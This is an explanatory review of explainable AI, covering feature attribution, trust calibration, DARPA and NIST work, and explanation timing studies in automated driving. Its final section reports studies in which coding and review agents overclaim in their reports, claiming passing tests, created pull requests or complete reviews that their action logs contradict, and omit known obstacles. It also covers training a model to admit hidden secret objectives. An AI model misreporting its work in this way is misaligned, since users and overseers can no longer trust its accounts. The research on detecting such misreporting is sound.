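# What Explainable AI Sets Out to Report, and How Feature Attribution Supports User Trust

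## What explainable AI is and where its aims come from

Explainable AI (XAI) is research and design that lets people understand why an AI system produced an output or took an action. Most of it concerns machine learning, in which a computer fits the rules that turn inputs into outputs to past data, instead of engineers writing them. The aims that researchers now repeat for the field are older than most of this work. They go back to a 2001 essay about buildings and devices that sense what people are doing, and they have changed a good deal since then.

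### One risk score

A hospital might give each patient, on discharge, a score for the risk of returning within thirty days, say 40%. The score comes from a model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to the records of earlier patients. The model's inputs, such as the patient's age, a blood test result and the number of earlier admissions, are called features. If a nurse can see the inputs and the score but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other, the model is a black box. The vendor may keep the formula secret, or the formula may have millions of terms, too many for reading it to help anyone.

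Some models are simple enough to read. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. With two features it might look like this:

z = −3 + 0.02 × age + 0.5 × earlier admissions

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights 0.02 and 0.5 apply to every patient, so they explain the whole model, which researchers call a global explanation. For an 80-year-old with two earlier admissions, the age term is 1.6 and the admissions term is 1.0, which makes z = −0.4 and the risk about 40%. Those two terms are a local explanation because they explain the output for one patient. A feature can have a large weight in the global explanation but contribute nothing to a local one, as happens with the admissions term when a patient has no earlier admissions. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US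 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses logistic regression to make the same distinction.

A black box has no such terms to read off, so they have to be estimated. Feature attribution methods divide credit for one output among the input features, and the signed number each feature receives is its feature contribution. Common examples are LIME and methods based on Shapley values. In the *Science Robotics* article *XAI*, Gunning, Stefik and colleagues (2019) call such explanations partial and reserve "full" for models that people can interpret completely.

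A partial explanation can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Suppose the screen shows "high risk: two earlier admissions", which any nurse would accept. If the model got its number mostly from the code of the ward where the patient stayed, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would have looked strange, and that would have been useful because the ward code may be a spurious feature, meaning one that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in later use. The 40% could be a good or bad estimate whether or not the explanation is faithful.

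In this literature, trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people deal with automated machines, argues that trust guides people most when a system is too complex for them to understand completely, as a black-box system is. *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019), which concerns automated driving, quotes Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. A nurse may distrust the score and follow it anyway because the ward's protocol requires it.

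Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. If the hospital fitted its model mostly to elderly patients, a nurse with calibrated trust would give the score weight for an 80-year-old but very little for a 25-year-old. Following wrong outputs is overreliance, and rejecting correct ones is underreliance. Kraus and colleagues describe both mistakes in automated driving. A driver who trusts the automation too little keeps driving when it would do better, and one who trusts it too much puts themselves and everyone else on the road at risk.

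### The 2019 aims and the 2001 essay

Gunning and colleagues say the field aims for XAI systems that explain their capabilities and understandings, explain what they have done, what they are doing and what will happen next, and disclose the salient information on which they act. They present these aims as general principles and support them with a single citation, to Bellotti and Edwards's *Intelligibility and Accountability*. Their reference list gives the date of that work as 2009, but it was published in 2001.

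Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, wrote about context-aware computing, in which rooms and devices sense where people are and what they are doing, and act on it. They were replying to a proposal by Dey, Salber and Abowd to build such systems from reusable components, separating the sensing and inference from the application that acts on the results. Bellotti and Edwards objected that an application built this way has no access to the reasons for its actions and so cannot usefully explain them to the user. Their objection also fits black-box machine learning models rather well, though they were not writing about machine learning.

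Their deeper objection was that systems misread human situations. The essay opens with a person dictating a document in a context-aware building while someone elsewhere asks the building to connect a call. The system could put the call through, ask first, or reply that the person is busy. The right choice depends on whether the person is in a bedroom or a library, whether the document is a resignation letter, who is calling, and even what the person is wearing. Sensors cannot reliably detect most of this. Even a thermostat, which measures temperature, cannot determine whether a room is too hot, since that depends on who is in it and whether they have just come back from a run. The occupant therefore sets it. Because the thermostat displays its setting, an occupant who finds the room sweltering at a sensible setting can work out that the air conditioner has failed.

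Bellotti and Edwards concluded that designers should not trust systems to act on people's behalf. People have to judge a system's proposals and overrule them where necessary, and they can only do that if they can see what the system has inferred. The same holds for the risk score, because the nurse knows that the patient's daughter moved in last week to look after her, and no feature records that.

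They derived four design principles from this. They did not mean them as hard rules, but they wanted designers who left one out to do so on purpose. The principles line up roughly with the 2019 sentence as follows, though the 2019 paper does not spell out the pairing.

| The 2001 principles | The 2019 aims |
|---|---|
| Inform the user of the system's current capabilities and understandings | Explain its capabilities and understandings |
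| Provide feedback: "What will happen if I do this?" and "What am I doing and what have I done?" | Explain what it has done, what it is doing and what will happen next |
| Enforce disclosure of identity and action: "Who is that, what are they doing and what have they done?" | Disclose the salient information on which it acts |
| Provide control to the user, and defer to her | (nothing) |

In 2001, the "I" in the feedback principle's questions was the user, and feedback meant what a good graphical interface already gave: a dialog box before an irreversible deletion, a progress bar, the moved file showing up in its new folder. By 2019, the questions still covered past, present and future, but they were about the system, and "What will happen if I do this?" had become "what will happen next". The new question leaves out the user's action, so a forecast of what the software will do doesn't tell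 a nurse whether a home visit would lower the patient's risk.

Disclosure also changed, and in the later version it concerns the inputs to a decision. In the essay it concerned other people, such as who was looking at a user's files or could see their location. Bellotti and Edwards mention a system at Apple that played a sound whenever someone opened a user's shared folders, and some users were disturbed to learn how often strangers did.

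The 2019 sentence has a basis elsewhere in the essay, where Bellotti and Edwards want systems to show "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it". That is close to what Gunning and colleagues ask for. But the sentence omits the fourth principle, control, which in 2001 was the reason for having the other three. Bellotti and Edwards matched the form of control to the amount of doubt about what the user wants. If the doubt is slight, the system may act, but the user needs an easy way to correct it. If the doubt is serious, the user should confirm the action first. If there is no real basis for a guess, the system should offer choices. Their example of poor control was AutoCorrect in Microsoft Word, which infuriated people more because it was so hard to stop than because it acted.

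The essay argues from cases and reports no experiment. Its closing forecast, that systems relying on heavy machine interpretation of human context "are destined to fail", has not held up, since people now use machines for such interpretation every day. The argument for control still holds, because better inference does not supply facts that nobody entered. But citing the essay does not show that explanations of the 2019 kind help anyone.

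### DARPA's programme

In May 2017, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a planned four-year Explainable AI programme, run by Gunning. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe eleven teams building systems, a twelfth team working on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. The explanations were meant for end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue, or an operator deciding whether to send an autonomous vehicle on another mission.

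Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of programme slides, gives six questions that such a user cannot get answered by an ordinary machine-learning system:

- why the system did what it did
- why it did not do something different
- in which cases it gets things right
- in which cases it goes wrong
- when the user can trust it
- how the user can put a mistake right

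For the risk score, "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" concern one patient's 40%. The questions about success, failure and trust concern the model as a whole, and a breakdown of a single score can't answer them. For example, the contributions to one 25-year-old's score wouldn't show a nurse that the training data held almost no 25-year-olds. The last question, about correcting errors, brings back some of the control that the 2019 sentence leaves out, but Gunning marks correctability as only "extra credit" among the programme's measures of a good explanation.

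The other measures were user satisfaction, the accuracy of the user's mental model of the system, task performance, and appropriate trust. Tests of the mental model included asking users to predict what the system would do, an ability researchers call simulatability. Gunning and Aha insist that only experiments with people can establish whether an explanation works. Their design compares users who get explanations with users who get none, users who get partial ones, and users of a standard system that cannot produce explanations.

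The programme rested on an assumption that the most accurate methods are the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph that places deep learning high on performance and low on explainability, with decision trees at the opposite end. They call the graph notional, and it plots no measurements. According to Phillips and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the assumption. She argues that a readable model often loses no accuracy, and that people should avoid black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless they can show that no readable model does as well.

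By July 2021 the programme's studies had involved about 12,700 participants, roughly 1,900 of them supervised by a researcher and the rest working alone. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who had taken over as programme manager, lists the findings. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, and explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. In one study, radiologists saw example scans chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs, and they could then predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition. One team used explanation methods to improve the model itself, comparing the evidence behind a prediction with the evidence from training, and raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%.

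The conditions Turek attaches are disappointing. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for the user to need them, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Results also shifted over time. Letting users give the system advice, such as rules for a self-driving car, raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did, which Bellotti and Edwards would probably have expected. The slides give no effect sizes for these lessons and credit a May 2019 evaluation of the programme's first phase, so the lessons are better read as the programme's working conclusions than as measured results. The least informative lesson is that users like explanations, since people can like an explanation that doesn't help them make decisions.

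### NIST's four principles

Phillips and colleagues approached the subject as measurement scientists, and their four principles describe properties that someone might one day test.

1. Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
3. Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
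4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence.

Explanation accuracy is another name for faithfulness. Its inclusion is the main advance on the 2019 sentence, which leaves the reader to assume that a system's account of what it did will be true. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was right. They also admit that it conflicts with making explanations meaningful. Most nurses couldn't follow a complete account of a large model, and an account short enough for a busy ward will leave things out.

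Phillips and colleagues illustrate the two situations that knowledge limits covers with a program that identifies birds. The program should report that it found no bird when shown an apple, and that the picture is too poor to name the species when shown a blurred bird. Such reports come closer to answering DARPA's question "When do you fail?" than a list of feature contributions does. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on building systems that report their knowledge limits or on testing whether they do. Neither their list nor the 2019 aims include user control.

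Phillips and colleagues also compare machines with people, citing research that found people's explanations of their own judgments to be largely unreliable too.

### Raising trust and calibrating it

These documents use "trust" to describe two different aims. Some authors want people to trust AI systems more, while others want people to trust a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which means trusting a poor system less.

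DARPA stated the second aim. Gunning and Aha want users to "appropriately trust" AI systems, which they measure by whether users know when to trust a system's recommendations and when not to. The word "appropriately" is easily lost. In the text above the *Science Robotics* article, Gunning and colleagues write that explanations are essential for users to "understand, trust, and manage" AI applications, and they mention "appropriate trust" again only near the end.

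NIST leans towards increasing trust, which Phillips and colleagues list among the benefits of explanation. They also recommend that systems observe knowledge limits, partly because this can increase trust, although a system that declines to answer a question would seem to lower trust where it ought to be low. In its news release on an earlier draft, NIST described its wider research as building trust in AI, in part by making systems more accurate and reliable. That is a sounder way to earn trust than explaining an unchanged system more pleasantly.

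*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines trust as warranted if it is caused by the system's trustworthiness, so that making the model more or less trustworthy would change the user's trust with it. By this definition, trust in a good model can still be unwarranted, in which case the user avoids problems only by luck. The paper calls on researchers to test explicitly for unwarranted trust and keep it to a minimum.

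Phillips and colleagues open their report with a story about one author's father, who had cancer and came to trust his treatment because his oncologist explained it well and had a good bedside manner. The treatment may have been excellent, but nothing in the story suggests that he would have trusted it less had it been worse. Similarly, a study that only asks users how much they trust a system before and after an explanation can't show whether their trust depends on the system's quality. To find out, researchers would have to vary how good the model is and measure whether trust changes with it.

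## Reporting what a system did, is doing and will do

One sentence in the 2019 aims covers what a system has done, what it is doing and what will happen next. Designers have to treat these as separate reports, because each draws on different information and helps people with a different decision. Most of the experiments concern self-driving cars, where people may have only seconds to use a report.

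### Past, present and future

A report on what a system did starts from a log. For the hospital's risk score, the log holds the model's version, its inputs at the time it ran, and the score. The user can use the report afterwards to correct or contest the result. Suppose the record shows two earlier admissions for the 80-year-old, but one belongs to another patient with the same name. With one admission, z falls from −0.4 to −0.9 and the risk from 40% to about 29%. A nurse who can see the logged inputs can spot the error and have the score corrected. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) similarly argue that cars should explain or justify their decisions, because these can seriously affect passengers and partly to meet transparency rules such as Article 12 of the EU's data protection regulation.

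Such a report fails when the log lacks what the user wants to know. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched six driving scenarios, including two crashes and two near-crashes, and asked the car questions. A person playing the car answered from notes on the weather, the road and who was at fault, and said "I don't know" when the notes held no answer. A real car's log would contain fewer answers, since no sensor records who was at fault. A report of the past can also fail because someone reconstructed the reasons afterwards and got them wrong. The same problem arises when language models describe their own behaviour.

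A report on what a system is doing draws on its current inputs and how it interprets them. In a car, the user sees a display or hears a short message during the manoeuvre and has to decide whether to step in. The report is useless if it comes too late, and it can do harm if it distracts the driver or is wrong. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) includes a simulated driving study of 232 people, first published as *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), in which some explanations contained errors while the driving stayed identical. The errors lowered people's ratings of the car's driving. Whether the lower ratings were fair depends on how a car's explanations are produced. If a car announces a lorry that isn't there, the mistake is evidence about the steering when the same software does both, but shows only that the announcements are poor when a separate program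 produces them.

Reporting what a system will do requires running the model on a situation that has not happened yet, so a log and the current inputs are not enough. In the hospital example, one more admission would raise the patient's score from 40% to about 52%. A passenger might see the car's planned path, or hear that it is about to change lanes. People use these forecasts to prepare for what is coming or to refuse it. The forecasts go wrong when circumstances change and the system makes a new plan. They also mislead anyone who reads them as forecasts about the world, because the 52% is what the model would output, and the patient may or may not come back.

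### Three levels of situation awareness

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, already described what a user needs to know in terms of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The most widely used definition, by Mica Endsley, divides it into perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do in the near future. The idea first attracted attention in aviation, as automation spread through cockpits and pilots had to keep track of what the aircraft was doing.

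*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) turns the three levels into requirements for explanations. An explanation for perception covers what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs. An explanation for comprehension covers why, in terms of the system's goals, its constraints or the features that mattered, so feature contributions mostly belong here. An explanation for projection covers what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change to get a different result.

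To fill in these levels, the designer starts from the user's job rather than the model, listing the user's goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires at each level. A nurse deciding who gets a home visit needs the score and its inputs, the reasons the score is high, and some idea of whether tomorrow's blood test could change it. The engineer who maintains the model needs different information. Anything that serves no decision should stay off the screen, because it confuses people and adds to their workload. Sanneman and Shah therefore use workload to decide how much to explain and how often, and they also consider trust calibration.

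It is tempting to match perceiving, comprehending and projecting with past, present and future, but they are different divisions. "What did it do?" and "What is it doing?" both belong to perception. "Why?" can concern any time at all. "Would it have braked without the hazard lights?" is a question about the past, yet it belongs to projection because answering it means running the system on a case that did not occur. A car approaching a parked van could supply all of these:

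| | Perceiving | Comprehending | Projecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | The car braked | It had detected a van with hazard lights | Without the hazard lights it would have driven on |
| Present | The car is braking | It detects a van with hazard lights | If the van moves off, the car will speed up |
| Future | The route planner has proposed a left turn | The turn avoids the blocked road | The car will turn left in seven seconds |

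The plan in the left-hand entry of the bottom row concerns the future, but it counts as an output because a planning program produces it and the user only has to perceive it. Once the car is carrying it out, the plan becomes a forecast.

The levels also help explain an older driving-simulator experiment that *Information vs situation* summarises. The car warned its drivers before braking. Drivers who heard only a description of the action, such as "The car is braking", drove poorly. They did better with a reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and preferred it. A description of the action adds little for someone who can feel the car slowing down. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) mentions a higher mental workload from the same combination.

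Endsley also devised a standard test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulated task at random moments, asks the person questions at all three levels, and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation.

### CW-Net on the track and in Las Vegas

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, used this test at the end of a study that began with a real car from the company Motional. The car's planner, the software that decides where to drive, is a deep neural network that the researchers trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. At each step it takes in a description of the scene, considers 146 possible trajectories, and gives each one a reward, which is higher the more the trajectory resembles what a human driver would do. The car follows the trajectory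 with the highest reward. If h is the network's encoding of the scene and τ is a trajectory, the planner picks the τ that maximises

R(E(h, τ))

Here E combines scene and trajectory into a list of numbers that nobody can interpret, and R converts the list into a reward. The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, replaces R with two new parts and picks the τ that maximises

R′(C(E(h, τ)))

C is a classifier that converts the uninterpretable numbers into values for eight or ten named concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist". R′ computes the reward using only those values. The researchers froze the rest of the network and trained C and R′ together. They trained C to match labelled driving scenes and R′ to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. In simulation, the two planners' driving differed by less than 1% on every measure. The dashboard shows the concept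 values for the chosen trajectory as percentages.

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the reward depends only on the concept values. Attribution methods applied to a finished black box don't guarantee this. But the guarantee doesn't extend to whether each value's name describes it accurately. On data held back from training, the classifier's average accuracy was 54%. Its recall was 77%, so it caught about three quarters of the cases where a concept applied, but its precision was 23%, so fewer than one in four of its positive readings were correct. The number beside "Approaching stopped vehicle" does influence the car, but it may be a poor measure of whether there is a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues reply that weak concepts are often the useful ones, since they reveal what the planner has failed to learn.

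On a private track, safety drivers thought aloud while they watched the display. The researchers set only a broad plan for each day and waited for surprises. In one, the car kept stopping just short of a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display indicated "Close to another vehicle", which meant within three metres. When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on, the value fell and the car set off. The display led the driver to the right prediction, but its design did not ensure that it faithfully reflected how the network drove the car, because this test used an alternative version in which the classifier ran alongside the original reward layer and had no influence on the driving.

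The car also kept braking beside a traffic cone. The driver suspected the cone, but the display showed "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaking just before each stop. The team removed the cone, and the car still braked in the same place. There was no stopped vehicle, but the explanation correctly showed why the planner braked, which is what a driver needs to understand phantom braking.

In one case, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, yet "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and became more cautious, using self-driving only at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner received no information about cyclists and had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the rider. A separate emergency system had been applying the brakes. The driver was therefore right to rely less on the car after seeing the display, even though the car had stopped safely in every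 test.

To test whether other people would learn the same lessons, Kenny and colleagues showed replays of the three events to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Participants chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, then watched again with the CW-Net display and answered again. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved, counting greater confidence in a correct reason as an improvement. Those who improved on the reasons also tended to improve on the predictions. No comparison group watched twice without the display, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the replays a second time.

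The researchers then took CW-Net onto public roads in Las Vegas, where, for safety, a person drove for several hours while the network ran in the background. The team picked out stretches where the human driving happened to resemble the planner's odd behaviour on the track, such as getting stuck beside other vehicles. They met no cyclists, so they used pedestrians instead.

The online study used these recordings and had 100 participants, one of whom the researchers excluded after attention checks. Each person watched six surprising events and six unsurprising ones. The videos showed CW-Net's concepts to 51 participants and the car's speed and steering to the other 48, so that both groups had something to read. After each video, the screen went black and six two-choice questions appeared, four on perception, one on comprehension and one on projection. The table gives the difference between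 the groups as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Positive numbers favour CW-Net.

| Questions | Surprising events | Unsurprising events |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: what are the car's inputs? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension: why is it doing that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection: what would it do if …? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three effects for surprising events were statistically significant. The largest, on perception, is probably the least impressive, because the perception questions ask about inputs that only one group could read off the screen. Projection matters most to a driver who may have to take over, and the effect on it was moderate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 1.01.

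Kenny and colleagues found no significant differences for unsurprising events after correcting for multiple comparisons, and they conclude that the explanations do no harm in routine driving. That seems too generous. The comprehension score was half a standard deviation lower with CW-Net, which would be significant at the usual 5% level for groups of this size if it were the only comparison. A display that raises so many false alarms could well confuse people when nothing unusual is happening, which is most of the time. Also, a human did the driving shown on screen, so the link that CW-Net guarantees between concepts and actions did not hold for anything these viewers saw. The study gives good evidence that people can learn from such a display, but weaker evidence about how they would fare in a car that CW-Net is driving.

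### Testing whether people can predict the system

The projection questions are a form of simulatability test. The researcher shows people an input, asks them to predict the model's output, and compares their prediction with the actual output, whether or not that output is correct. In a counterfactual version, people see one case and predict how the output would change if the input changed. The driver at the traffic cone unintentionally took such a test, since the car should have driven on once the cone was gone if the cone was the cause.

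The natural way to test a report of what a system will do is to have users predict the system's behavior in new situations. A forecast on a dashboard covers one situation, but users will meet many others. Asking them whether they feel they understand the system does not show whether they can predict what it will do.

The choice of test cases makes a large difference. Suppose the hospital's model flags patients above 30% and is right about nine in ten of them. A nurse who judges patients well will predict most of its flags by being right herself, even if she knows nothing about the model. Cases where the model errs, such as its 25-year-olds, are more informative, and nurses who see explanations have to be compared with nurses who saw the same cases without them. The radiologists in DARPA's programme passed a test of this kind when they predicted the algorithm's output better than they predicted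 the collapsed lung. The explanation also must not reveal the model's output, because a nurse who reads "high risk because of two earlier admissions" can predict a high score without understanding the model.

A good result still doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. At the pick-up zone, the driver correctly predicted the car's behavior from a display that had no part in driving it. That may be good enough for someone deciding whether to take over, but an engineer who wants to repair the planner needs to know what caused the behavior.

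### Before the action or after it

Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations and Expectations*, tested the timing of explanations with eight people in a driving simulator. Each person took four drives in which the car made unexpected manoeuvres. On one drive the car gave no explanations. On the others it explained each manoeuvre seven seconds beforehand, explained it within a second afterwards, or explained it beforehand and asked the driver's permission. Average trust was 5.9 when the car explained beforehand without asking permission, and 5.6 on each of the other drives. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers had not expected significance with so few people.

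*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) reports the same group's full experiment, with 32 people. This time, trust ratings were significantly higher when the car explained its actions beforehand than in any of the other drives. When the researchers averaged the drives with explanations before and after the action, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Neither anxiety nor mental workload changed significantly. Du and colleagues think timing may explain why earlier studies disagreed, since all but one of those that found benefits had the car explain first. In the exception, the explanation followed a request that the driver take over. It did not raise trust significantly, but people felt they understood the system better.

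This result calls for caution because each drive had different events, so the effect of an explanation's timing can't be separated from the effect of its content. The explanations given beforehand were about an oversized vehicle and heavy traffic, while one of those given afterwards was about a truck that had stopped abruptly. The car also behaved sensibly throughout, so the experiment can show that early explanations raise trust, but not that they help people distrust a car when they should.

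*When to Explain?* (Chen, Liao and Sundar, 2024) varied the quality of the system in a study of 303 people that was not about cars. Explanations given beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, and explanations given afterwards when it was not. People who received both tended to feel that their trust was better calibrated, though this was self-reported.

It is still unclear how early is early enough. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) had 17 people play a computer game in which a single word named the colour of the coins to collect. Players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the word, close to the three seconds the researchers' earlier model had predicted. The researchers treat three seconds as the least a person needs. But that figure is close to an average, so slower people will need longer, and presumably a driver looking at a phone will too.

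A newer experiment, *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), compared two policies for whether and when a driverless car should speak. In virtual reality, 41 people sat in the passenger seat of a simulated car. Under one policy, the car announced every event as it began. Under the other, it announced an emergency vehicle at once, delayed two messages by 20 seconds, and stayed silent about three events, including a pedestrian whom the passenger could see crossing. The selective policy cut ratings of interruption from 3.71 to 2.14 on a seven-point scale, while average trust was practically identical, at 4.95 and 4.96. Passengers did not rate delayed messages as significantly less useful, but they rated the car's communication as less useful in all three silent cases.

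The averages were equal, but people who already trusted automated cars responded much better to the selective policy than people who did not. For one passenger, silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". This makes silence awkward as a general policy, because it withholds evidence about the car from the passengers who most want it. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023), which tested explanations on real roads, suggests using the estimated traffic risk to decide when to deliver them, particularly when passengers already have too much information.

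### Matching control to doubt

Among these experiments, the drive on which the car asked permission comes closest to the user control that Bellotti and Edwards wanted. People gave the car lower trust ratings and thought it less intelligent than when it explained and then acted without asking. But when Du and colleagues had them rank the four drives by trust, they ranked asking permission about as high as explaining beforehand, and higher than explaining afterwards.

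Bellotti and Edwards judged control by how easily people get the outcome they want, not by how often they have to intervene, so they would not have had the car ask every time. Under their rule, a system should make its action easy to correct when there is slight doubt about what the user wants, ask for confirmation first when the doubt is serious, and offer a choice of actions when there is no basis for a guess.

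In the simulator, the car asked the driver, "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?" Almost every driver would want this, so under the rule the car should have pulled over without asking and let the driver correct it. The car also asked, "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" This was a better question because drivers may disagree about whether a detour is worth it. The experiment treated both questions alike, so its results are weak evidence about the rule.

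The rule also helps decide which report the user needs. To correct an action, she needs to know what the system just did. To confirm one, she needs a forecast before it happens, and to choose between several, she needs a forecast for each. A confidence figure such as CW-Net's percentages does not determine which of these applies, because it concerns what is on the road and not what the passenger wants. For example, high confidence that the road ahead is blocked does not indicate whether the passenger would rather wait or walk.

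Confirmation also takes time. The drivers in the simulator had seven seconds between the explanation and the question. A car that detects a child running into the road cannot wait even the three seconds people need to act on a single word, so it has to brake first and explain afterwards.

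## Language models that report on their own behaviour

In the driving studies, researchers designed the displays and messages that reported what the car was doing. A language model, which produces text by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next, writes its own reports in ordinary words when someone asks what it did and why. These reports may well be true, but how well they read is not evidence either way.

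### Why a fluent answer can miss the cause

Suppose the hospital gives a language model the records of forty discharged patients and asks who should get the first home visit. The model names a patient, and the nurse asks why. The model again computes likely next words, this time from a conversation that includes its first answer. It has learned from human writing what a good reason for a home visit looks like, so it writes that the patient has had two earlier admissions. It could write the same sentence if it had picked her because her record came first. The computation that picked her may influence the explanation, but no step checks whether the explanation matches that computation.

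The real causes of a model's behaviour can be too odd to guess. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a random-number function, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". The researchers established that these names caused the error by changing them to "a" and "b", after which it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

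People also give wrong explanations for their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently attributed their choices to reasons that were demonstrably not the causes.

### Checking reports against the log

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by opening files, running commands or sending messages. The software around the model records each action in an action log as it happens. A self-report is the model's own account of what it did, usually written as a closing message to the user. The log does not show why the model acted, but the model does not write it, so researchers can use it to check that account.

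Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made this comparison for 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents on their own projects. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. A low figure is to be expected, because a summary should be shorter than the log, and a typical session had 59 actions while a typical report made four claims. The unsupported claims are more worrying, because many of them reported results that no action in the log could have produced. In the examples below, "PR" means pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review.

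| Claim in the report | What the log held |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Text searches through the test files, but no run of the tests |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands inspecting an automated build, then file reads, but no new pull request |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | The command that posted the comment |

It is harder to say how common such claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a second language model judge the claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 66 of these claims, but the human reader accepted only 36. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall estimate that 35% of claims lacked support. The model's leniency is a useful finding because asking one model to check another's report is the obvious shortcut.

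Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a claim that a computer can check. They asked agents running on twelve models to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each model could take in all the files at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared nowhere else. A language model compared the agent's report with this coverage record.

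In 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%, the agent had not covered every file. The reports on those incomplete reviews divided as follows:

- 52.8% claimed a complete review
- 27.5% left the gap unmentioned
- 19.6% admitted it

Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only about 10% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in 66%. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in the rest. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered everything. Skipping files would raise the miss rate whether or not the agent admitted it, but the false claim leaves the user with no reason to look again.

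Agents' admissions of failure or partial completion seem more credible than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense if training rewards agents for appearing to finish. In one case, the agent vouched for the output of a final program file that differed from every version it had run.

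A report can also mislead when the agent did everything it describes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A faithful report would have given the test result, mentioned the stand-in, and listed a real start as untested.

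OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both more likely than the older GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The acknowledgement is in its safety report on the two models, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Training a model to admit things

Developers can also train models to report more honestly, provided they have cases where they know the honest answer. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 school-level factual questions they had written. The model answers the question correctly in one conversation and wrongly in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

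The test was quite unlike the training. The researchers gave the model longer tasks in which, half the time, its instructions also contained a second objective that it was to keep confidential. Afterwards they asked it whether it had one. They scored the answers with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here recall is the share of secret objectives that the model admitted to, and precision is the share of its admissions that were true. The untrained model never admitted anything and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98, and in at most 1% of cases it confessed to an objective it did not have. When asked what the objective was, the trained model gave 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

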